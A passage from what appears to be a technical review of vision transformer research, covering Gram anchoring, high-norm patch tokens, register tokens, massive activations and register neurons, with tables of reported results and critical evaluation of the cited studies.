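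In ViT-L, neither anchor consistently improved matching. The iBOT anchor improved segmentation and detection but made video tracking worse, and it hardly changed how well appearance could be decoded. The DINO anchor made all six kinds of appearance information easier to decode from the last layer, though not as easy as in DINO alone. It also improved tracking and the detection of copied images, but it made patch matching worse and somewhat reduced accuracy in segmentation and detection.

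These results look less contradictory when compared with the anchor's own strengths. The ViT-L trained with DINO alone was better than the iBOT version at preserving appearance, but worse at matching, segmentation and detection. Anchoring to it moved the network towards DINO on all four. In ViT-B, DINO alone was better at matching, and the anchor improved matching. Weng and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that an anchor's usefulness depends on which properties its teacher has preserved. This is still a hypothesis, because there were only two model sizes and one run per setting, and the small gain in tracking in ViT-L does not fit it well.

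A clean similarity map from a Gram-anchored model is not enough to show that the model's tokens preserve texture or can be matched between images, so region-by-region inspection needs a separate test for each property.

### Gram anchoring on medical images

Medical imaging can test whether the gains carry over to other kinds of picture. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter network on 500 million small tiles cut from microscope slides of tissue. They trained it for 450,000 steps with DINO's and iBOT's losses, then added Gram anchoring for another 20,000, using the checkpoint from step 200,000 as a double-resolution Gram teacher.

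The benefits were small. Overlap rose from 0.644 to 0.657 on one of two tasks that involve outlining cell nuclei and stayed at 0.633 on the other. The average over ten classification and segmentation tasks rose from 0.776 to 0.780. An index of how strongly the similarity between tiles reflects tissue type rather than hospital of origin rose from 0.881 to 0.892. But predictions of gene activity from the tiles got worse. The average correlation fell from 0.414 to 0.404, and the correlation for colon tumours fell from 0.303 to 0.261.

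The comparison can't isolate the effect of the Gram loss, because the anchored network also trained for longer, with a lower learning rate and a more slowly changing teacher. Li and colleagues did not run a control that continued training without the loss. Most of their tests also used the CLS token joined to an average of the patch tokens, which would hide many changes in single patches. Only the two segmentation tasks tested patch tokens directly, and their results conflict on whether anything improved.

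Other medical projects have treated Gram anchoring as one part of DINOv3's training method. *MedDINOv3* (2025) used it when training on 3.9 million CT slices. *Pretext Matters* (2026) used the rest of the method but left out Gram anchoring because its dataset and models were small. That choice follows from DINOv3's finding that dense features decline in large models and long training runs. Weng and colleagues' results make it less safe, since their 12-layer ViT-B lost much of its patch-matching ability within 300 passes through ImageNet and regained most of it with the right anchor.

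## High-norm patch tokens and register tokens

Gram anchoring counters a gradual loss of local detail across many patch tokens. A different problem, found in many vision transformers, affects only a few patch tokens per image but changes them much more. Their norms become several times larger than those of the other tokens, and these tokens lose much of the information about their own patch and take on information about the whole image.

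Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across these tokens because LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, worked well with the first DINO but poorly with DINOv2. LOST links patches with similar tokens, starts from the patch with the fewest links and grows an object from there. It did poorly with DINOv2 even though DINOv2 was excellent at segmentation with a trained probe. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in plain background areas, while the first DINO's maps had none. The spots also appeared in the maps of DeiT-III, a network trained with labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

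### Where and when the tokens appear

Darcet and colleagues measured the norms of the patch tokens at the output of the giant DINOv2 model, ViT-g. Most were between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group had norms several times higher. The researchers chose a cutoff of 150 by eye, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it, which would be about six in an image of 256 patches.

The high-norm tokens began to separate from the others around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after about a third of pretraining. Of six model sizes, from Tiny to giant, only the three largest had them at the output.

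The long tokens also tend to occur in plain background, such as sky. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* compares each patch with its four neighbours just after the first step of the network, before any attention, and finds that patches whose tokens later become long are unusually similar to their neighbours. The network loses little by overwriting these patches' tokens, because the neighbours hold nearly the same information. This fits the expectation from the gradients that plain background would be the easiest place to store image-level information.

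Whether a patch's token becomes long depends on the patch's position in the grid as well as its content. Long tokens were more common near the edges of the image, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens exceeded the cutoff. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is because people usually photograph objects in the centre. The long tokens also formed vertical stripes, which came from the way the training code shrank the grid of position embeddings for small crops. The stripes disappeared when the researchers added smoothing to that step.

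### What probes find in high-norm tokens

Linear probes recovered less local information from the high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones:

| Probe on the giant DINOv2 model | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
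| Aircraft model (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car model (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

The higher pixel reconstruction error for high-norm tokens is all the more striking because these tokens tend to occur in plain patches, which should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones. However, Darcet and colleagues trained one probe for each of the two local tasks. If they fitted each probe to all the tokens together, it learned mainly from ordinary tokens and may have missed local information that high-norm tokens hold in a different form.

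For the classification tests, the researchers picked one token at random from each image, either ordinary or high-norm, and trained a classifier on these tokens. The classifier identified the aircraft model 79.1% of the time from a single high-norm token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. This is strong evidence that high-norm tokens hold information about the whole image, since a patch of sky contains almost none about which aircraft is in the picture.

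On ImageNet the gap was only 3.2 points, but later studies found larger ones. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured 68.3% for high-norm tokens and 50.0% for ordinary ones in the same giant model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% for a high-norm token in the Large model, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% for the CLS token.

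Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve image-level information. The probes support the claim about storage but do not test whether the network later uses the stored information.

### How registers work

Darcet and colleagues added a few register tokens to the sequence, right after the patch embedding layer, so that the network could store image-level information in them. Each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image. It takes part in attention and passes through the MLPs like any other token, but its final output is discarded, so the loss never depends on it directly. A 2020 machine translation model had already used extra tokens of this kind as memory.

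The researchers trained DeiT-III (ViT-B), OpenCLIP (ViT-B/16) and DINOv2 (ViT-L) with and without registers. They normally used four registers, which added less than 2% to the computation. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from the output of all three models.

The table shows each score without and then with registers. The first three tasks use linear probes, and the last uses LOST.

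| Network | Image class, ImageNet (%) | Segmentation, ADE20K (%) | Depth error, NYUd | Finding objects, VOC 2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Most probe scores barely changed, but object discovery improved by 15 to 20 points in two of the networks. This makes sense because LOST compares tokens directly and starts from the patch that is similar to the fewest others. A single unusual background token can make it start from the wrong patch, while a trained probe can learn to ignore that token. Even with registers, DINOv2 did not match the original DINO's 61.9% on object discovery.

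With registers, OpenCLIP got slightly worse at finding objects on this benchmark and two others. The researchers had run LOST on OpenCLIP's attention value vectors. In separate similarity maps, the keys and queries showed spots in the background, but the values did not. The matrix that computes the values apparently filters the spots out, so there were none for registers to remove. This explains why OpenCLIP did not improve, but not why its scores fell by 1.7 to 3.1 points, which may just reflect differences between two training runs.

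One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps. Performance on dense tasks was best with a moderate number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy kept rising as more were added, up to 16.

### What registers change in the other tokens

The registers seem to take over the role of the high-norm tokens. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a high-norm token correctly predicted the aircraft model 73.3% of the time. In a model with one register, the register did so 71.1% of the time. The very high norms also moved to the registers.

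Adding registers hardly changed ordinary patch tokens. A probe recovered their exact position 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with four, and the pixel errors were 15.9 and 16.0. Registers therefore repair the few patches that the network would otherwise overwrite, but they don't make the remaining patch tokens more local. They remove misleading spots when someone inspects a model region by region, but they don't add detail elsewhere.

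The benefit of registers for dense tasks is also uncertain in very large models. While developing DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues trained versions with 7 billion parameters for 150,000 steps. Without registers, high-norm tokens appeared mostly in the background. Adding four registers removed them and raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.4% to 86.6%, but the segmentation score fell from 53.2 to 53.0.

They also tried an attention bias, which adds one learned key and one learned value to each attention step. These vectors are the same for every image, so they can't store information about a particular one. The bias still reduced the problem, though some high-norm patches remained and segmentation fell to 52.7. This suggests that high-norm tokens do more than store image-level information. They may also receive attention that isn't useful elsewhere, which requires no information about the image.

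Registers do not fix another kind of extreme value, found in the 7-billion-parameter models, where the same few coordinates became very large in every patch of every image. Because this happened in all patches, their norms stayed similar. Penalising these coordinates during training lowered performance, but removing them afterwards made little difference. Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying the final layer norm, which scales these coordinates down, before using the last layer's tokens. For earlier layers, they rescale each coordinate using its mean and spread over many tokens. Otherwise, the few large coordinates can dominate any cosine similarity between patches.

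Whether registers help can also depend on how the network encodes position. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained label-supervised networks with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's position. Adding ordinary registers slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy at all three model sizes, for example from 84.61% to 84.37% in the largest. They argue that if only the patches are rotated, how well a register matches a patch depends partly on the patch's position, which distorts attention. Giving the registers their own, faster rotation raised the largest model's accuracy to 84.86%.

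### Smaller models and hierarchical models

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the main measurements in 2026 and added smaller models. They confirmed the results for the giant DINOv2 model but found that, in other families, size poorly predicts which models have high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP's Base model had them, and their norms were higher than those in the much larger Huge model. The norms in DeiT-III's Small model formed a single group with a long tail, so its feature maps looked noisy rather than showing a few clear spots. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach et al., 2025) also found high-norm tokens in smaller models, where registers only partly fixed the problem.

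For the probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues treated the longest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. The 2% cutoff picks out some tokens even in a model with no unusual ones, which makes DINOv2's Small model a useful control. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| Model | Position, ordinary tokens | Position, longest 2% | Image class, ordinary tokens | Image class, longest 2% |
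|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| Swin Small | 19.4 | 13.4 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVTv2-b2 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, as in the giant DINOv2 model, the highest-norm tokens were about 10 points better than ordinary tokens for predicting the image's class, but much worse for reconstructing pixels. They did not clearly lose information about position, because the ordinary tokens had little of it to begin with. Ordinary DINOv2 tokens encoded position far better, even though DINOv2's images had about seven times as many patches to choose from. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this difference to iBOT's patch loss, which OpenCLIP and DeiT-III lack. We would expect this from the gradients, although the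 models also differ in data and training.

The last two rows show hierarchical networks, which merge neighbouring patches in deeper layers. Both average their final tokens instead of using a CLS token. In Swin, the highest-norm tokens were slightly better than other tokens for predicting pixels and class, but worse for predicting position. In PVT, they were worse for pixels and class but gave the exact position every time.

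The perfect score in PVT probably reflects how few tokens its final grid has. With 7 × 7 = 49 tokens, the 2% with the highest norms amount to about one per image. If that token usually sits in one of a few fixed places, a probe can learn to associate a high norm with those places. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead credit PVT's convolutions, which mix neighbouring patches and preserve their layout. That would explain the good scores for ordinary tokens, but not why the highest-norm tokens do so much better. Either way, a high norm does not imply image-level content in a hierarchical network.

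### The missing norms in DINOv2 Large

Baxevanakis and colleagues found a mismatch between the attention and feature maps of DINOv2 Large, and concluded that the spots in the attention maps were high-attention tokens rather than high-norm tokens. The mismatch seems to depend on where they measured.

They measured norms after the last layer, just before the final layer norm. Jiang and colleagues tracked norms through the same model and found that high-norm tokens appear in the MLP of layer 17 (of 24, counting from 0) and keep their high norms through the second-to-last layer. The highest norm then drops so far in the last layer's output that high-norm tokens are hard to tell from ordinary ones, so Jiang and colleagues identified them one layer earlier.

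The last layer computes its attention weights from the tokens that enter it, which still include the high-norm ones, whereas the feature map shows the tokens that leave the layer, after the norms have dropped. The spots in the attention map are therefore probably high-norm tokens after all. The block-by-block maps of Baxevanakis and colleagues support this, since they show artifacts in the later layers of the Large model, a few of which remain at the output.

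The distinction between attention artifacts and high-norm tokens is still valid, but DINOv2 Large is a weak example of it.

The same issue affects the claim that only the largest DINOv2 models have high-norm tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) found patch tokens with norms above 100 in the second-to-last layer of the Base model, and these tokens behaved very differently from the rest. Both earlier studies had found no high-norm tokens at the Base model's output. Checking only the output can therefore miss high-norm tokens in earlier layers, where they could still affect other tokens through attention.

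### Which objectives produce high-norm tokens

The table combines the results from these studies with two further cases, SigLIP 2 (a newer version of SigLIP) and diffusion transformers:

| Training | High-norm patch tokens found | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | DeiT-III, Small to Huge | – |
| Captions | CLIP and OpenCLIP, Base and larger; SigLIP 2, Base to Giant | – |
| DINO and iBOT losses | DINOv2 Base (inside the network), Large and giant; DINOv3 7B without registers | DINOv2 Small, at the output |
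| DINO loss alone | – | DINO, Small and Base |
| Masked pixels | – | MAE, Large |
| Removing noise from images | – | Diffusion transformers, Base to Huge |

Darcet and colleagues suggest that MAE has no artifacts because its loss is purely local. The loss doesn't require the network to summarise the image, so setting tokens aside for that purpose is less useful. Model size can't explain the absence, because they examined a ViT-L, which is large enough to have high-norm tokens when trained with DINOv2's losses. However, their evidence that MAE has no artifacts was a map of the tokens' principal components, which is a less direct test than a plot of norms.

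The first DINO counts against this explanation. It uses only an image-level loss, yet its patch tokens have normal norms, so such a loss is evidently not enough to produce high-norm tokens.

DINO's models may have been too small, or trained on too few images, to develop high-norm tokens. The released models go up to ViT-B and were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, while in DINOv2 the high-norm tokens appeared at the output only in larger models and after long training. But size can't be the whole explanation, since OpenCLIP has high-norm tokens at the same Base size. Settling this would require training a large network for a long time with DINO's loss alone and without registers. Weng and colleagues trained such networks up to ViT-H, but gave all of them four registers.

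Diffusion transformers provide a test of the explanation for MAE. These networks generate images by learning to remove noise, and they must produce an output for every patch. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) found that the patch tokens have nearly uniform norms, as in MAE. But when they added registers, some of these developed very high norms, even though the loss was still computed only on patches.

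High-norm tokens can therefore arise without an image-level loss, provided the network has spare tokens. Starodubcev and colleagues argue that patch tokens in a diffusion transformer are not spare, because the loss depends on all of them, whereas registers are outside the loss. They found that patch tokens in some large text-to-image models occasionally developed high norms in the middle layers, but these norms returned to normal in the later layers, where each token has to produce its own patch.

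A better version of the explanation for MAE may be that its patch tokens are too useful to overwrite, because the decoder needs local information from the visible patches to fill in the missing ones. MAE also has a CLS token that its pixel loss doesn't use, so that token could serve as a register. Measuring the CLS token's norm would be a simple way to test this.

The same reasoning explains DeiT-III and CLIP, where no loss requires a patch's final token to describe that patch. DINOv2 is harder to explain because it has a patch loss. But that loss does not directly train the final tokens of visible patches, and it could reinforce image-level content already in the teacher's patch tokens. Nobody has tested whether this happens. The first DINO remains an exception to this reasoning, since its training constrains patch tokens as little as DeiT-III's does.

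### The claim that high-norm tokens carry texture

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) dispute that high-norm tokens hold image-level information. They trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2's Small model, with separate ones for the highest-norm patch tokens and for the registers of a second model. They then had a vision-language model describe the nine patches where each feature was most active. Features from the registers mostly matched high-level concepts, while those from the high-norm patch tokens, which the researchers call a "texture sink", mostly matched background and texture.

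The main problem is the choice of model, DINOv2 Small, because two studies had found no high-norm tokens at its output. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, a percentage taken from the giant model, where it resulted from a cutoff between two separate groups. In a model with only one group, that percentage selects tokens whose norms are slightly above average. In the control test by Baxevanakis and colleagues, the highest-norm 2% of tokens in DINOv2 Small predicted the image's class only 1.4 points better than the others.

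The Small model may have unusual tokens inside the network. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a few tokens with high-norm keys in its last layer, though most of these tokens looked normal at the output. But layer norm is applied before the keys are computed, so a high-norm key doesn't imply a high-norm token. A plot of the token norms at layer 8 would show whether a separate group exists there.

The labelling method is also biased towards the texture explanation. High-norm tokens tend to occur on plain background, so a description of the patch underneath will mention background and texture whatever the token encodes. If a token on a patch of sky encoded "aircraft", the patch would still show only sky. Repeating the analysis with CLIP's features gave similar results, but the bias remains if the comparison still relies on what the patches look like.

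They then removed the five most active features from the tokens and measured how much the final patch representations changed. Cosine similarity fell by 48.17% for the registers and 0.31% for the long patch tokens. Removing the five *least* active features lowered it by nearly as much, 47.05% and 0.28%. Those features should contribute very little, so most of the change in the register model probably came from replacing the registers with the autoencoder's reconstructions, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original tokens.

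Varma and colleagues recognise that the particular features hardly matter, and attribute the drop to a limit on how much damage the registers can absorb. Replacing one register with its average had almost no effect, but replacing a second lowered similarity by about 0.50. This is good evidence that the network depends on its registers as a group, but we can learn little from it about high-norm patch tokens, especially if the model has none.

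In larger models, probe results contradict the texture explanation. High-norm tokens in the giant DINOv2 model are poor for reconstructing pixels and good for identifying aircraft, the opposite of what we would expect from tokens that specialise in texture.

Ro and colleagues provide further evidence from sparse autoencoders on CLIP and three other families. They first took two crops from each of 1,000 images, offset by one patch, so that most patches had identical pixels in both crops and only their positions and a thin strip of surrounding image differed. The high-norm tokens often moved to different patches. They then measured how far the attention in one crop would have to move to match the attention in the other. For DINOv2 Base, the distance was 6.96 patches for high-norm tokens and 0.61 for the rest. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the distances were 5.39 and 2.50.

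These numbers somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because attention on a few high-norm tokens changes completely if one of them moves, while attention spread over many patches changes little. Movement alone does not rule out texture as an explanation, since neighbouring patches of sky have the same texture. It does show that a patch's own pixels don't determine whether its token becomes high-norm.

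Ro and colleagues divided the autoencoder's features by how far their activity moved between the two crops. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the features that moved a lot had an average activation of 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on others. Removing these features from all patch tokens barely changed the segmentation score (25.9 to 26.0), while removing the stable features lowered it to 11.7. Segmentation evidently relies on the stable features, which fits the view that they are local.

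The researchers call the moving features "global", but movement is only indirect evidence of what a feature encodes. The classification results are more informative, but mixed. Removing the moving features slightly improved classification from averaged patch tokens in all three CLIP models, so a classifier does not need them. In the CLIP model with the highest input resolution, however, removing the stable features also improved accuracy, from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the remaining features must hold a lot of information about the image's class, at least in that model.

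### What registers hold in other networks

In DINOv2, high norms and image-level information usually occur in the same tokens, but in diffusion transformers they occur in different ones. Starodubcev and colleagues trained linear probes on individual registers from the fifth of 12 layers. Probes on some registers predicted the image's class with about 90% accuracy, others with about 40%, and some with only 2%. The registers with the highest norms gave the least accurate predictions. Some of the lower-norm registers attended to distinct parts of the picture, such as a bird, its beak or the jungle behind it, while those with the highest norms showed no clear pattern.

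A high norm is therefore not a reliable sign of image-level content. In these networks, the highest-norm registers seem mainly to absorb norm that would otherwise build up in the patch tokens. Adding registers lowered the norms of all patch tokens and made the feature maps smoother when the input was very noisy. DINOv2's registers don't affect ordinary patches in this way.

Registers also improved the generated images, although there were no high-norm patch tokens to remove. After 200 passes through the data, they lowered the Base model's FID score, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, from 7.39 to 5.30. Registers helped when added after four layers but not when present from the first layer, and 32 worked better than four, so the usual recipe of four registers from the first layer is a poor default outside the networks it was designed for. Models that generate compressed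 features instead of pixels gained less, and some got worse.

Registers can also be useful outputs themselves. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to reconstruct a 3D scene from several images, with 16 registers per image. In a quarter of the layers where images exchange information, only the registers can attend across images. They then pass this information to the patch tokens of their own image. This change reduced computation in the main part of the network by about 23%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

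The researchers kept these registers instead of discarding them, and found them useful for controlling robots and matching scenes with language. The architecture makes these registers carry information about the whole scene, so the result doesn't show that ordinary registers would be equally useful. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding DINOv2's registers to a classifier that already used the CLS token and the average patch token brought no clear improvement. Even in the 3D network, the registers could not replace all direct exchange between patches. Accuracy fell considerably when only registers could communicate across images in every cross-image layer.

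## The neurons that create high-norm tokens

A probe can predict the class of the whole image from a high-norm token, but this doesn't show where the high norm comes from or whether the network uses the information in the token. Later experiments traced the high norms to a few neurons and showed that, at least for classification, the network often needs only a constant from these tokens. This suggests that the tokens act as attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention from most other tokens almost regardless of the input.

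### Massive activations as constant biases

A token can have a high norm because all its coordinates are fairly large or because a few are enormous. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found enormous coordinates, which they called massive activations. When LLaMA2-7B processed a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's output were massive. The largest was over 2,000, while the median size was about 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only in the first word and the first full stop or line break.

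When Sun and colleagues set these numbers to zero in one layer, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set each number to its average over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The numbers have to be large for the model to work well, but they don't have to vary with the text, so they act like the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$.

Layer norm helps to turn them into a constant for attention. A token's standard deviation depends almost entirely on its massive coordinates, so dividing by it shrinks the other coordinates towards zero. The normalised token is then nearly the same for every text, and so are its key and value. If $s$ is the sink, a head's output for token $i$ is

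$$o_i = A_{is}\,v_s + \sum_{j\neq s} A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

If $v_s$ is constant and most tokens give the sink a similar weight, the first term adds nearly the same vector to all of them. Because the attention weights sum to one, attention to the sink also leaves less weight for the other tokens.

To test this account, Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value (an attention bias) in every head. This model predicted text as well as a standard GPT-2 but had no massive activations. Siméoni and colleagues later tried the same attention bias in DINOv3.

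Some vision transformers also have massive activations. The Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 had fewer than four per image, always in the same coordinates but in different patches from image to image. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero caused a large drop in accuracy, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in any layer of DINOv2 Small. Varma and colleagues studied layer 8 of that model, so this is further reason to doubt that we can learn anything about high-norm tokens from their "texture sink".

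### Fixing registers at their average

In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations were all in one of the four registers. Sun and colleagues then replaced every register, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This removes everything a register holds about the particular image. They did the same to the CLS token of MAE models. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet:

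| Network | Original (%) | Extra tokens fixed at their average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers, Small | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers, Base | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DINOv2 with registers, Large | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| DINOv2 with registers, giant | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| MAE, Base | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| MAE, Large | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| MAE, Huge | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that registers are learned biases rather than stores of image-level information. Their DINOv2 results show that classification doesn't need image-specific content in the registers. The registers may still hold such content, since classification could be getting the same information from the CLS token and the patches.

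The MAE result is weaker evidence. These models had been fine-tuned with labels to classify images from the average of the patch tokens, which trained the patch tokens to carry class information. The CLS token may have had a different role during pretraining. The test also doesn't show that the network needs the CLS token as a bias, because showing that would require removing the token. MAE's patch tokens had no massive activations, although in the Large model one coordinate was large in every token.

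Accuracy is also a poor measure of how the patch representations change. When Varma and colleagues replaced two registers of DINOv2 Small with their averages, the final patch representations changed drastically, yet Sun and colleagues fixed all four registers in a model of the same size and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. Both results could hold if the CLS token remains usable for classification while the patch tokens change. Fixed registers could then still harm dense tasks.

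### Finding the neurons

Each MLP in ViT-B/16 has 3,072 hidden neurons. A neuron with activation $a_n$ adds the vector $a_n w_n$ to the token, where $w_n$ is a fixed column of the MLP's second weight matrix. A few very active neurons can therefore give a token a high norm.

Jiang and colleagues followed the highest-norm patch token through OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 across 1,000 images. Its norm jumped in the MLP of layer 6 (the 12 layers are numbered from 0), and the CLS token's attention became concentrated on high-norm patches immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the highest-norm token. Maps of their activity matched the positions of all the high-norm tokens almost perfectly.

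Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons and find them automatically:

1. Run $M$ images through the network and list, for each image $i$, the set $O_i$ of patches with norms above a threshold.
2. For every neuron $n$ in every layer $\ell$ up to a chosen layer, average its activation over those patches:
$$\bar a_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$$
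3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest averages.

For OpenCLIP, they used a threshold of 75 and kept ten neurons from layers 0 to 5. The search can stop before layer 6 because changing the earlier neurons also changes the activations there. In DINOv2 Large, where the norms jump in layer 17, they kept 45 neurons.

### Moving and silencing high-norm tokens

A neuron that is active wherever a token has a high norm might cause the high norm or merely respond to it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by copying each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and setting the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch developed a high norm and attracted the CLS token's attention, while the other patches did neither. The researchers could also arrange high-norm tokens in a chosen shape, such as a heart.

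The same edit on random neurons had little effect, even when they were given the high activations of register neurons, so the effect must also depend on the direction $w_n$. The register neurons examined had unusually large weights in a few shared coordinates, which would produce the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found.

The experiment shows that these neurons control where high-norm tokens appear. It doesn't explain why the neurons normally respond to plain background, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that attention layers and position encodings may also contribute.

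Setting the register neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. In zero-shot classification, the model works without a trained classifier by choosing the class name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector.

Jiang and colleagues then kept the neurons silent and gave each attention head one extra key and value, both averaged over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no layer had high-norm tokens. This is the best evidence for the constant-bias account in a vision transformer, because the averaged key and value could not carry information about the image being classified.

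### Registers without retraining

The ability to move high-norm tokens also provides a cheap repair. Jiang and colleagues add one extra token to a finished model, starting from a vector of zeros, and move the register neurons' activations there. This test-time register takes over the high norms and leaves the patches without them. The table compares it with trained registers in DINOv2 Large:

| Task | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
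|---|---|---|---|
| Image class, ImageNet (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K (% overlap) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Finding objects, VOC 2007 (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Finding objects, COCO (%) | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| Attention map against object outline (% overlap) | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The test-time register provides most of the benefit of trained registers, including a gain of more than 21 points in object discovery on VOC 2007. The small differences between the last two columns may come from separate training runs. In OpenCLIP, object discovery hardly changed (30.8% to 30.9%), as with trained registers. However, the overlap between attention maps and object outlines rose from 34.7% to 40.0%.

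One register seems to be enough for this purpose. Spreading the neurons' activations over five test-time registers instead of one barely changed what the registers contributed to other tokens (cosine similarity 0.985). When Jiang and colleagues merged four trained registers into one by keeping the largest value in each coordinate, the similarity was lower, at 0.834, so trained registers may do more than hold large activations.

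Vision-language models inherit high-norm tokens from their image encoders. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, these tokens drew attention from the language model. Adding a test-time register to the image encoder removed the resulting spots from the attention maps, while the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing an image sink changes a model's attention map but barely changes its answers. The fix is therefore mainly useful for inspecting attention maps or for methods that rely on them.

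Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which the name of one object appears as text on another. They located the text with a text-recognition program and moved high-norm tokens onto it. On about 1,000 images, the attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). The network evidently lost what those patches showed instead of moving it elsewhere. A high-norm token could hide a small object in the same way, although such tokens usually occur in patches with little visual information.

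### A fixed direction in the weights

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) had earlier reached the stronger conclusion that high-norm tokens contain almost no information about the input. On 500 images, the high-norm tokens of the giant DINOv2 model had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the others. High-norm tokens in the same image were on average 3.1 degrees apart, while the average for all patch tokens was 72.8 degrees. The average direction of the high-norm tokens differed by 5.5 degrees between images.

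The explanation in *SINDER* uses singular values. Any matrix $G$ is a sum $\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, with perpendicular unit vectors $u_k$, perpendicular unit vectors $v_k$, and sizes $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$. Multiplying a token $x$ by $G$ therefore gives

$$Gx = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x)\,u_k.$$

If $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the rest, the result points close to $u_1$ for almost any $x$. For example, with $\sigma_1 = 100$, $\sigma_2 = 5$ and a token that has equal components along $v_1$ and $v_2$, the result is 2.9 degrees from $u_1$.

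Wang and colleagues approximated each layer by a matrix. They assumed a one-token input, which reduces attention to its value and output matrices. They also ignored the division in layer norm and fitted a matrix to the MLP's nonlinear step using 100,000 random inputs. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gave $G$. After layer 20 of 40, $u_1$ was very close to the direction of the actual high-norm tokens, although the calculation used no images.

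This predicts the direction of high-norm tokens but not which tokens will become high-norm. Only about 2% do, even though every token passes through the same weights. Register neurons could explain which ones do, since they activate at only a few positions and write fixed directions there. This is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues studied smaller models.

*SINDER* repairs the network by fine-tuning it so that each defective token moves towards an average of its neighbours. The fine-tuning changes only the singular values of certain weight matrices, in ten layers at a time, and took about six hours on one GPU with 30,000 images. Segmentation on ADE20K improved from 48.8 to 51.1, compared with 49.0 for a model with trained registers. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 86.5% to 86.3%, so the adjusted network can do without high-norm patches with little loss of accuracy.

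### Do these tokens vary with the image?

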